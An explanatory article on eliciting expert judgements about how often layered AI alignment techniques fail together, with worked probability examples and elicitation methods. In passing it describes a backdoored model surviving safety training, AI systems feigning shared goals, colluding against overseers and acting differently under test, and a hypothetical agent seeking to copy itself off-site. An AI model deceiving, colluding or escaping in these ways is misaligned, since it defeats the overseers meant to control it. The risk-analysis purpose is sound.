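# Eliciting joint failure probabilities for alignment techniques from experts

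## Layered safety and the probability of failing together

An alignment technique is a method for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave as its developers intend. The best-known example is training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers apply several techniques to the same system in the hope that at least one will work when the others fail. How much this helps depends on the joint failure probability, which is the probability that all the techniques fail in the same situation. Researchers can measure something similar for today's safeguards, but they have almost no data on catastrophic failures of future systems, so they have to ask experts. Structured methods for doing this are called expert elicitation.

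### Why developers combine techniques

Alignment researchers traditionally looked for a single technique dependable enough to ensure safety on its own. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call this the unitary model of AI safety and reject it. They argue that catastrophic risks demand an extremely high level of safety, which no single technique guarantees. They point to a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a language model with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Three standard kinds of safety training could fail to remove the backdoor even in combination. This is a reason not to trust any one of the three, and also an early warning that layered techniques can fail together.

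Developers give similar reasons. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that there is likely no single intervention that is the solution, and describes stacking defences so that a safety incident would occur only if all of them failed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it reports rebuilding the safety system for one of its models on this principle. Individual layers can fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past a model's safeguards about half the time.

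The strategy is called defence in depth, and nuclear engineers developed it long before AI developers adopted it. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels. The first prevents abnormal operation, and the second detects and controls it. The third uses safety systems to handle accidents that the designers foresaw, the fourth limits severe accidents, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant. If one level fails, the next comes into play. The group calls the independence of the levels a key element and notes that a fire, flood or earthquake can threaten it by starting an accident and disabling the equipment for coping with it at the same time. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) raises the same concern about small modular reactors, where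 several units may share a control room or a reactor pool.

Writers on AI have adopted both the term "defence in depth" and the requirement that the layers be independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes defence in depth as layers of independent technical, organisational and societal safeguards, and compares them to the vaccines, masks and hand-washing that together hold back an infection. This description relies heavily on the safeguards being independent. A nuclear designer can put two pumps in separate rooms with separate power supplies, but nobody has an equally simple way to separate two methods of training the same neural network.

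James Reason's popular model of layered safety compares barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include rules for marking left and right on X-rays, a protocol for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a check of the records and the mark in the operating room. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. This assumption is unreliable because barriers can share a cause of failure. If the X-ray is mislabelled, a surgeon who signs the site from it and a colleague who later checks the mark against it will both pass the error on.

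### Seven techniques

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques, and the same seven serve as examples throughout what follows.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and the developer uses those judgements to train the model towards the behaviour people prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the human judges with an AI model that applies written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization also relies on imperfect supervision. A weaker supervisor, such as a human, trains a more capable model directly, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

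Two further techniques are meant to extend what a human can supervise. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. In iterated amplification, a human splits a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

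In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of neural activity inside a model that are associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposal for a different kind of system, which explains observations and answers questions with stated uncertainty but does not act in the world to pursue goals.

Developers cannot yet build some combinations of these techniques. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering fit together fairly easily with current training methods. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and alignment in one process, whereas current methods instil most abilities before alignment. Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods, and whether it can be combined with the others is an open empirical question.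 A joint failure probability therefore means little until someone specifies which techniques are combined and how.

Each technique also has failure modes, which are conditions under which it has a non-negligible chance of failing. Dung and Mai tabulate which of seven failure modes threaten each technique and find a good deal of overlap. Turning that overlap into a probability that techniques fail together takes a little probability theory.

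### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

A technique's marginal probability of failure is the probability that it fails, whether or not another technique does. If two hypothetical techniques, A and B, each have a marginal failure probability of 0.2, then across 100 equally likely situations, A fails in 20 and B fails in 20. These marginal probabilities don't determine how many situations make both techniques fail.

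The conditional probability supplies the missing piece. It is the probability that B fails given that A has failed, or in the picture of 100 situations, the share of A's 20 failures in which B fails as well. Multiplying gives the joint probability:

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

A and B are independent if learning that A failed leaves the probability that B fails at 0.2. The joint probability is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the two fail in exactly the same cases, the conditional probability is 1 and the joint probability is 0.2, so B adds no protection. A and B are dependent whenever the conditional probability differs from the marginal one.

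| Chance that B fails, given that A fails | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (independence) | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 (same cases) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Every row of the table, which counts cases out of 100, has the same marginal probabilities, so an expert who knew A and B thoroughly, but only separately, could not say which row is true. Dependence can also lower the probability that both fail to less than 0.04, if B tends to hold in situations where A breaks.

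Whether techniques fail together affects which ones are worth adding. Suppose a developer already uses A, which fails with probability 0.2, and can add one more technique. B also fails with probability 0.2, independently of A. C fails with probability 0.1, but only in situations where A fails too. Adding B lowers the joint failure probability to 0.04, while adding C lowers it only to 0.1. B is therefore the better addition, even though C is more reliable on its own. Dung and Mai likewise argue that research funding should often prioritize techniques that fail in different situations from most others over techniques that fail less often but in the usual situations.

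The independence assumption matters much more as the number of techniques grows. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that has a failure probability of 0.01 with ten techniques that each have a failure probability of 0.1. If harm requires all ten to fail and their failures are independent, the joint probability is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, it is 0.1, which is a billion times higher and ten times the failure probability of the single technique.

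Neither extreme is a realistic forecast, but 10⁻¹⁰ is the more fragile of the two. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance of an event that defeats all ten techniques at once, the joint probability is about one in a million, ten thousand times higher than the product. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), discussing protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, explains that when separate failures are rare, even a small common cause can dominate the total. Two barriers that could each do the job are redundant, but not necessarily independent. Very low probabilities are also hard to check. The IAEA group's goal for future nuclear plants was a probability of severe core damage below 10⁻⁵ per year of operation, and it considered much smaller values difficult to validate. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ with no time period attached is not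 strictly comparable, but it is a hundred thousand times smaller and concerns a technology with far less operating history.

### Why counting failures does not settle it

Researchers can count how often the filters that guard present-day chatbots fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) takes the attack prompts developed against each safeguard and runs them against all the others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises one such count, in which all fifteen measurable pairs of defences tended to fail on the same prompts, and joint misses were more frequent than multiplying the individual miss rates would predict. These results give some reason to expect dependence elsewhere, but they do not provide the joint failure probability for a catastrophe.

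One obstacle is sample size. Even if A and B failed together with probability 0.003, which would be alarmingly high for a catastrophic failure, a thousand independent tests would show no joint failure about one time in twenty. A laboratory would need many millions of tests, sampled fairly from the situations that matter, to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million.

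Fair samples are harder to get. The systems do not exist yet, and OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. OpenAI also acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match actual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them than they would in use, and that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make both A and B look sound in the same experiments. Both could then fail together in actual use, and the tests would have missed the overlap they were supposed to measure.

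Airlines and power station operators learned much of what they know about joint failures from accidents, which were terrible but left an industry behind to study them. AI developers cannot plan to wait for a series of catastrophes to estimate the probability of one.

So when technique A is meant to work on a future system, the 0.2 is someone's reasoned degree of belief, not a share of counted cases. The 100 situations become 100 equally plausible ways things might turn out, and the arithmetic stays the same.

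### Expert elicitation and who takes part

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, defines expert elicitation as formalised methods for extracting and combining expert judgements to produce probability estimates and quantify their uncertainty. The methods are formal in that the organisers fix the questions in advance, ask every expert the same ones, and record the experts' reasons along with their answers.

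Expert elicitation commonly involves three roles. The experts give probabilities and explain their reasoning. A facilitator explains the questions and runs the discussion without pushing the group towards an answer. An analyst checks the numbers, combines them and feeds them into a model. In small projects the same researchers often act as facilitator and analyst, which saves money but means that people with a stake in the model run the discussion that produces its inputs.

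*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The organisers first give each expert the full risk model and background material, and each expert makes an estimate alone, with written reasons. The organisers then bring the group together to discuss the quantities on which the experts disagree most. Experts can change their estimates after the discussion, but the group does not need to reach a consensus. Finally, the organisers combine the individual estimates.

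In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts gave four figures for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. For technique A, an expert might answer 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2, with 80 per cent confidence. Analysts can use such answers to set the inputs of a risk model and the uncertainty around them. This takes a lot of work, since just one of that project's models required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

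Finding qualified experts may be harder than getting enough of their time. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that meaningful estimates need experts who know both the area of risk and AI development, and that such people are rare. Some suggested skilled forecasters as a partial substitute, while others doubted that general forecasting skill would carry over to such new and technical questions. Even fewer people can estimate joint failure, because a specialist in debate may know little about representation engineering. Estimating the probability that one technique fails given that the other has failed requires someone who understands both, or two specialists who can explain their techniques to each other well enough in the discussion round.

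## What a yes/no table of failure modes leaves undetermined

The overlap that Dung and Mai found between alignment techniques comes from a table that marks whether each of seven techniques is prone to each of seven failure modes. They posted the analysis in October 2025 and published it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The table is a sensible starting point for estimating joint failure because it identifies conditions that could defeat several techniques at once. But it contains no probabilities, and the same marks are compatible with very different probabilities of joint failure.

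### The table and how Dung and Mai filled it

Dung and Mai separate general failure modes from specific ones. A specific failure mode threatens a narrow family of similar techniques. If true claims are no easier to argue than false ones, for example, debate fails but representation engineering does not suffer. General failure modes can threaten techniques that work in quite different ways, so they are the likelier source of joint failure. The table covers seven of them:

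- Safety tax: making a system safe costs something, often performance, and developers are unwilling or unable to pay.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- Early deception: early in their development, systems start pretending to share their developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow task causes bad behaviour in many unrelated areas, as happened when researchers trained language models to write insecure code.
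- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is about as hard as producing it.
- Dangerous generalization: systems behave well in training but differently in new situations.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
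| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Dung and Mai filled in the cells by argument, using published results where they existed, and describe the analysis as highly exploratory. The evidence behind the marks is uneven. RLHF gets a "yes" for emergent misalignment because researchers had produced the effect in models trained with RLHF. RLAIF gets a "yes" by analogy, because both techniques feed similar judgements into a model through the same kind of training algorithm, but OpenAI had not disclosed whether it used RLAIF on the models in that experiment. Debate's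 "no" for early deception depends on mathematical results showing that honest strategies can win under idealized assumptions.

Dung and Mai's main conclusion is that relying only on the three techniques that are easiest to use today, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, carries high risk. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai are more hopeful about pairing debate with representation engineering. Early deception threatens representation engineering but not debate, and four of the failure modes that threaten debate don't affect representation engineering. They write that the pair "prevents almost all failure modes", if the two are compatible, and they call for research on fitting debate into current training methods. They also rate Scientist AI and iterated amplification as promising in theory, since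 these have the fewest failure modes, but expect private companies to resist the safety tax.

Dung and Mai's written discussion differs from their table in a few places. The table leaves it unclear whether capability jumps threaten Scientist AI, but in the text they conclude that they do, partly because even a system without goals of its own could manipulate people if it were capable enough. Iterated amplification has a "no" for deception and collusion in the table, but in the text they warn of both among the AI systems working on separate pieces of a task. Representation engineering has a "yes" for dangerous generalization, which they also call a key failure mode when discussing the technique. In their conclusions, however, they describe the technique as prone to early deception but not to the failure modes that threaten debate, which include dangerous generalization.

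These differences affect the recommendations. If the text is right about iterated amplification, the technique has four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering, and no longer belongs among the most promising. If the table is right about representation engineering, the two recommended techniques share a failure mode. Some disagreement of this kind is hard to avoid with yes/no marks, since a small change of mind about a borderline case flips the cell.

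### What two marks in one column can mean

A "yes" means that under the stated condition there is a "non-negligible chance" that the technique fails. Dung and Mai set no threshold. In ordinary usage the phrase covers anything from a few per cent to near certainty, so a technique that would fail 5 per cent of the time gets the same mark as one that would fail 95 per cent of the time. The table also contains no estimate of how probable each condition is.

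Two techniques can also have a "yes" in the same column for different reasons. RLHF is prone to capability jumps because people cannot judge work far beyond their own abilities, even if the system improved gradually. RLAIF is prone to them because a sudden jump between generations could leave the judging model too weak to evaluate the new one. If a system slowly became superhuman, RLHF might therefore fail while RLAIF still worked, whereas a sudden jump that stopped below human level might cause only RLAIF to fail.

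Because of the safety tax, developers might not use Scientist AI even if it would work. Anyone estimating a joint failure probability has to decide whether an unused technique counts as a failed one.

### A sum over conditions

To get from marks to a probability, an analyst can divide the future into conditions, estimate how often each technique fails under each condition, and add up the results:

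P(all fail) = Σ P(z) × P(F₁ | z) × P(F₂ | z) × … × P(Fₙ | z), summed over every z

Here z is one condition, P(z) is its probability, and P(F₁ | z) is the probability that the first technique fails when z holds. The conditions must cover every possibility without overlapping.

The formula has a long history in software reliability. Engineers sometimes commission two separately written programs for the same safety job, for instance in railway signalling, so that one can act if the other fails. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, explain that some situations are harder to program for than others. Even if the two teams never speak to each other, both are more likely to make mistakes there, so the probability that both programs fail together is higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities.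 The excess grows with the variation in difficulty. If the two teams find different situations hard, the joint probability can be lower than the product.

Suppose again that techniques A and B each have a failure probability of 0.2, and that they share one failure mode, which occurs with probability 0.15. When the failure mode is present, each technique fails 80 per cent of the time in one version of the example and 30 per cent of the time in the other. In both versions, the failure probability when the mode is absent must bring each technique's overall failure probability to 0.2.

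| | Each fails 80% of the time under the failure mode | Each fails 30% of the time under it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode present, both fail | 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.096 | 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0135 |
| Chance that each fails when it is absent | (0.2 − 0.12) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.094 | (0.2 − 0.045) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.182 |
| Failure mode absent, both fail | 0.85 × 0.094² ≈ 0.008 | 0.85 × 0.182² ≈ 0.028 |
| Joint failure probability | about 0.104 | about 0.042 |

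With the 80 per cent figure, the joint failure probability is more than two and a half times the 0.04 expected under independence. With the 30 per cent figure, it is barely above 0.04. Dung and Mai's method would give A and B a "yes" in the same column in both cases. The joint probability also depends on how probable the failure mode is. If each technique fails 80 per cent of the time under the failure mode, but the failure mode's probability is only 0.01, the joint probability drops to about 0.044.

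The multiplication inside the sum assumes that once z is fixed, learning that A failed does not change the probability that B fails. Whether this is reasonable depends on how finely the analyst describes the conditions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the same point about AI models that answer the same test questions. If two models both succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones, they agree far more often than their overall accuracy would predict, but the difficulty of the questions may account for all of the extra agreement. Likewise, the failures of A and B in the example are dependent overall but independent once the analyst knows whether the failure mode is present.

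The assumption is harder to defend for alignment techniques than for programs written by separate teams, because developers often apply several techniques to the same neural network in sequence. If training on human ratings taught a model to conceal its aims, that training could also change the internal patterns that representation engineering is used to detect. An analyst can add such links to the list of conditions only after someone has thought of them.

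### Limits on the joint probability when dependence is unknown

Suppose an analyst knows that A and B each fail with probability 0.2 and nothing else. The joint probability can be as high as 0.2, if they fail in exactly the same cases, or as low as 0, if their failures never overlap. An overlap becomes unavoidable only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. If A and B each failed in 70 situations out of 100, they would have to fail together in at least 40. In general:

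max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. Narrowing them requires further information, because some pattern of dependence produces each extreme. For larger stacks, the upper limit is the smallest marginal probability. In the earlier example of ten techniques, the range is 0 to 0.1. Assuming independence gives 10⁻¹⁰, which is close to the most favourable value possible.

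The same reasoning shows how much the earlier result depended on independence within each condition. If A and B again each fail 80 per cent of the time under the common failure mode, they must fail together in at least 60 per cent of those cases, whatever the dependence between them. The joint probability is then between 0.09 and 0.2. If they each fail 30 per cent of the time under that mode, the joint probability can fall anywhere in the full range from 0 to 0.2. Knowing that a condition is severe for both techniques therefore raises the lower limit considerably, but knowing that it is mild does not by itself reduce the upper limit.

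An analyst who has some idea of the dependence can do better. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, describe dependence by the correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent events and 1 for events that always occur together. For A and B, the joint probability is 0.04 plus 0.16 times the correlation, so a correlation between 0 and 0.4 gives a joint probability between 0.04 and 0.104. They warn that many correlations are impossible for given marginal probabilities. With marginals of 0.3 and 0.2, a correlation of −1 would imply a joint probability of −0.123, and only correlations from about −0.33 to 0.76 are possible. For A and B the lowest possible correlation is −0.25, and an expert who doesn't check such limits can easily give an impossible value.

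Bishop and Strigini narrow the range by asking about the worst condition. If failures are independent within each condition, and no condition makes A fail more than 80 per cent of the time, the joint probability is at most 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the worst condition makes A fail only 30 per cent of the time, the limit is 0.06. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* applies similar reasoning to a safety system with one hardware channel and one software channel. A useful upper limit requires only the software's overall failure probability and knowledge of how the hardware's varies. This would help in alignment when researchers understand one technique much better than the other.

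Knowing the failure probability under the easiest condition also helps limit how often two techniques could fail together. Bishop and Strigini studied about 3,000 programs written for one simple problem, where the failure probability ranged from about 0.10 on the easiest inputs to 0.23 on the hardest. With so little variation, two programs could fail together at most about 17 per cent more often than if they failed independently. The limit is this tight partly because the programs failed fairly often even on the easiest inputs. Bishop and Strigini add that nobody yet has a credible way to obtain such figures in advance for a particular safety system. An alignment analyst would have to ask experts for them.

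### How many numbers a full answer takes

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of techniques. *Measures of Variability for Bayesian Network Graphical Structures* (2010) states that a full joint distribution over yes/no variables needs one probability for every non-empty subset of the variables. Seven techniques therefore need 2⁷ − 1 = 127 probabilities, from the probability that RLHF fails to the probability that all seven fail. *A discrete version of CMA-ES* (2018) gives the same formula and describes the number as far too large when there are many variables.

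A natural way to reduce the number of questions is to ask only about single techniques and pairs. *Multivariate Bernoulli distribution* (2012) counts K(K − 1)/2 pairs among K variables, so seven techniques have 21 pairs. With the seven marginal probabilities, that makes 28 numbers, which only approximate the full distribution. For example, suppose a third technique is added to A and B, also with a failure probability of 0.2, and every pair is independent, so any two fail together with probability 0.04. If all three were fully independent, they would fail together with probability 0.008. But the same pairwise probabilities also allow a value of 0, if the third technique always holds when the other two fail, or 0.04, if it always fails when they do.

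A developer interested in one fixed stack needs fewer numbers. The probability that all seven techniques fail is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through seven factors. The later factors are hard to estimate, because few experts could say much about how debate would perform if six other techniques had already failed.

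Conditioning on failure modes does not automatically reduce the number of probabilities experts must estimate. Seven failure modes, each present or absent, make 128 combinations. Experts would have to estimate the probability of each combination and the probability that each of the seven techniques fails under it, which comes to 1,023 independent numbers. Models such as Bayesian networks and copulas reduce this number by making assumptions about which dependencies matter.

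### The case for reporting bounds

With so many unknowns and so little evidence, some risk analysts would rather not give a single probability. In *Concerns, Challenges, and Directions of Development for the Issue of Representing Uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophic events, and discuss alternatives, including interval probabilities and qualitative methods.

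Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses the example of a six-sided die to argue for describing AI risk with two measures, Belief and Plausibility. Someone has seen only three of the die's sides, one with a star and two blank. If those sides are representative, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. The evidence guarantees only one star in six, so Belief is 1/6. It rules out only the two blank sides, so Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two measures ignorance, which the single figure of 1/3 conceals. If nothing were known about the dependence between A and B, Belief in their joint failure would be 0 and Plausibility 0.2, the same as the Fréchet bounds. Lohn cautions that the two measures do not always act as limits on a probability, especially when experts contradict one another.

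Lohn proposes that whenever policymakers ask for the probability of an AI risk, they also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Without those answers, a probability of 0.25 for a catastrophe could come from an expert who is certain about the odds or from one who has almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. The answers would also help show whether a joint failure estimate of 0.04 reflects reasons to think that two techniques fail separately or only a lack of reasons to think otherwise.

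Analysts need to ask these questions because the answers can greatly change the result and cannot be recovered afterwards. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the rest of each expert's judgement is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If it is confidence that no catastrophe will occur, combined Belief falls to 0.042 or 0.03, depending on which of two standard rules is used. Lohn concedes that having several rules with such different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. Experts also have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, and may be less accurate. Lohn responds that the main aim is to understand and communicate risk better.

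Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, stays closer to ordinary probability and calculates the full range of results that the evidence allows. Iskandar argues that independence is a substantive assumption, which analysts should make only when they can defend it. The worked example is about how many animals to test before letting an imported herd through inspection. Some inputs describe the disease and the cost of an outbreak, and others describe the accuracy of the test. When the two groups were assumed to be independent, the probability of an expected loss above 3 million lay between 0 and 0.475. When their dependence was left unspecified, the upper limit rose to 0.525. A conventional analysis with a single distribution gave a median loss of about 1.4 million in both cases, so it barely showed that the dependence mattered.

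Most of the width in Iskandar's example comes from poorly known inputs. The range of 0 to 0.2 for A and B is a harder case because it remains even when the analyst knows both marginal probabilities exactly.

### Whether an interval can guide a decision

Suppose a developer will deploy a system protected by A and B only if their joint failure probability is below 0.08. An interval from 0 to 0.2 does not settle whether to deploy. Iskandar describes several rules for such cases. One is maximality, which rules out an option only if another option does better under every probability in the range. Here deploying is better if the true probability is 0 and worse if it is 0.2, so maximality permits either choice.

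*A note against the maximality rule* objects to this outcome, using AI policy as an example. If someone's probability lies between 0.45 and 0.65, it can be permissible for them to support a pause in AI development, oppose one or do nothing. The essay compares the procedure to motivated reasoning, because a person can excuse any option by finding one plausible scenario in its favour, without asking how likely that scenario is.

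A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. It gives a clear answer, which is not to deploy, but it always assumes the worst dependence, so it gives B no credit for any tendency to fail in different situations from A. The worst-case failure probability is 0.2 for A alone and still 0.2 for A and B together. Adding technique C from the earlier example, which fails with probability 0.1 but only when A fails too, lowers the worst case to 0.1, so the rule would favour C over B. This is the wrong choice if B in fact fails independently of A.

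Elga (2010) presses the objection further in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, arguing that no plausible rule tells people with interval probabilities how to act. Suppose someone is offered two bets in sequence. The first costs 100 dollars if A and B both fail and pays 15 dollars otherwise. The second pays 105 dollars if both fail and costs 10 dollars otherwise. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars. Yet each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities of joint failure between 0 and 0.2, so a person using maximality may decline both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not established the conclusion, and interval methods remain in use.

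For joint failure, a more practical answer is to collect a little more information before choosing a rule. If experts agree that no condition would make A fail more than 30 per cent of the time, and the techniques fail independently within each condition, Bishop and Strigini's upper limit on the joint failure probability is 0.06, which is low enough to justify deployment. If they agree instead that a condition with probability 0.15 would make each technique fail at least 80 per cent of the time, the joint probability is at least 0.09 whatever the remaining dependence, and the developer should not deploy. Either judgement settles whether to deploy, which the marginal probabilities and the yes/no table leave open. Such judgements are difficult to get. In health economics, Iskandar's field, elicitation methods often concentrate on marginal distributions, and Iskandar describes the elicitation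 of dependence as underdeveloped.

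## Asking experts about dependence

Most elicitation methods deal with one uncertain quantity at a time. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the technical reasons why so few statisticians use them. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the smaller literature on dependence and describes many ways to ask about it, from requesting a joint probability directly to offering a list of verbal labels. An analyst can convert the answers to any of these questions into a joint failure probability, though some conversions need strong assumptions and all of the methods require the experts to have the same events in mind.

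### Defining the event

Two experts could give very different answers to "What is the probability that RLHF and debate both fail?" without disagreeing, because they interpret the question differently. One might answer 0.01, thinking of a catastrophe caused by next year's models, while the other might answer 0.9, thinking of any harmful answer from a far more capable system over the following decade.

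The organisers therefore have to say what counts as failure, for which system, and how capable that system is. They also have to say whether joint failure means failing in the same period or on the same demand, reliability engineers' term for an occasion when a safeguard has to work. Suppose two safeguards each face 1,000 demands a year and each fail on any given demand with probability 0.001, independently. Each has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once during the year, and the chance that both do so is about 40 per cent. The chance that they fail on the same demand is about 0.1 per cent. An expert asked only for the probability that "both fail this year" could reasonably give either 40 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

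Finally, the question must say whether the techniques are used together, and how. If the debaters are copies of a model that RLHF has trained, a flaw left by RLHF carries over into the debate. If a developer uses RLHF on one product and debate on another, it doesn't. A usable version of the question might run as follows:

> A developer has trained an AI agent with RLHF. The agent can complete software projects that take a skilled engineer a month. During its first year of use, it finds for the first time a password that would let it copy itself to an outside computer. It can do this only if a human judge approves the request after watching two copies of the agent debate whether granting it is safe. If the agent does not ask to copy itself, a member of staff submits the same request as a test. What is the probability that the agent asks and the judge approves?

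Here RLHF fails if the agent makes the harmful request, and debate fails if the judge approves it, whoever made it. Without the staff member's test, debate would face a harmful request only after RLHF had already failed, and debate's marginal probability of failure would have no clear meaning. The wording also specifies that the developer is using both techniques, so experts don't have to guess whether anyone would pay for debate. But this precision makes the event narrow. The agent might cause harm in ways that never come before the judge, so a fuller assessment would need several such questions.

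Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, prefer questions about things that someone could observe, because the answers are more credible and easier to defend. They also advise organisers to fix the marginal probabilities before asking about dependence. Suppose two experts both say that B fails in half the cases where A fails. This means strong dependence if the first expert believes that B fails 20 per cent of the time overall, but independence if the second believes that B fails 50 per cent of the time. Without agreed marginals, an analyst cannot meaningfully combine their answers, and some experts may refuse to answer. In the examples below, A and B keep their marginal probabilities of 0.2.

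### Joint and conditional probabilities

The most direct question is "What is the probability that A and B both fail?" The answer needs no conversion, but it is hard to give. An expert who gives each technique a 0.2 chance of failing and sees no connection between them has to multiply 0.2 by 0.2 to get 0.04, and Werner and colleagues report that people find even independence unintuitive when asked this way. Some people also hear "and" as "and then" and give the conditional probability instead.

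It may help to ask experts to count cases, as in, "Picture 100 equally plausible ways things could turn out. In how many do A and B both fail?" Frequency wordings like this have improved people's answers about single quantities. It is less clear whether they also improve answers about dependence, because few researchers have tested how the wording of dependence questions affects the answers.

A conditional question might be "Suppose you learn that A has failed, and nothing else. What is the probability that B has failed too?" The analyst multiplies the answer by A's marginal probability, so if that is 0.2, an answer of 0.5 gives a joint probability of 0.1. An expert who sees no connection between the two failures repeats B's marginal probability, 0.2, with no arithmetic. Conditional questions were the most common form in the 53 case studies that Werner and colleagues collected, partly because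 most of those studies used Bayesian networks, which take conditional probabilities as inputs.

The words "you learn that" matter because A's failure is evidence that should change the expert's opinion of B. It may suggest, for instance, that the system is more deceptive than anyone had thought. An expert who instead imagines that the developer has switched A off will leave out this evidence and answer something close to 0.2. Both questions are reasonable, but only the answer to the first can be used to calculate the joint failure probability. People also sometimes reverse a conditional question and estimate how likely A is to fail given that B has failed.

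Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles describe a study of how extreme rain affects Dutch roads and tunnels. The organisers asked experts what percentage of the rainfall in Rotterdam that lasted more than four hours also brought more than six millimetres. Each threshold was the 95th percentile, the value that only 5 per cent of cases exceed. An alignment question could copy this design by calling a technique failed when it lets through more than a stated share of harmful requests. The rainfall experts had the advantage of many real storms on which to base a percentage.

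### Correlations and verbal labels

Another approach is to ask "On a scale from −1 to 1, what is the correlation between A failing and B failing?" If the answer is r, the conversion is:

P(A and B fail) = P(A) × P(B) + r × √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

For A and B this is the earlier 0.04 + 0.16r, so a joint probability of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.375.

The difficulty, as Miralles-Dolz and colleagues warned, is that the marginal probabilities rule out many correlations. If two other techniques, D and E, have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the probability that both fail is at most 0.1. The product of the marginals is 0.04 and the product of the standard deviations is about 0.147, so the highest possible correlation is (0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 0.147, or about 0.41. An expert who says 0.5 to mean "moderately related" has therefore given an impossible correlation.

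Rare failures also make correlations easy to misunderstand. If two techniques each fail with probability 0.001, a correlation of 0.1 puts the joint probability at about 0.0001, a hundred times what independence would give. The second technique then fails in about a tenth of the cases where the first does. The correlation sounds negligible, but few people would think so if they saw it written as a conditional probability.

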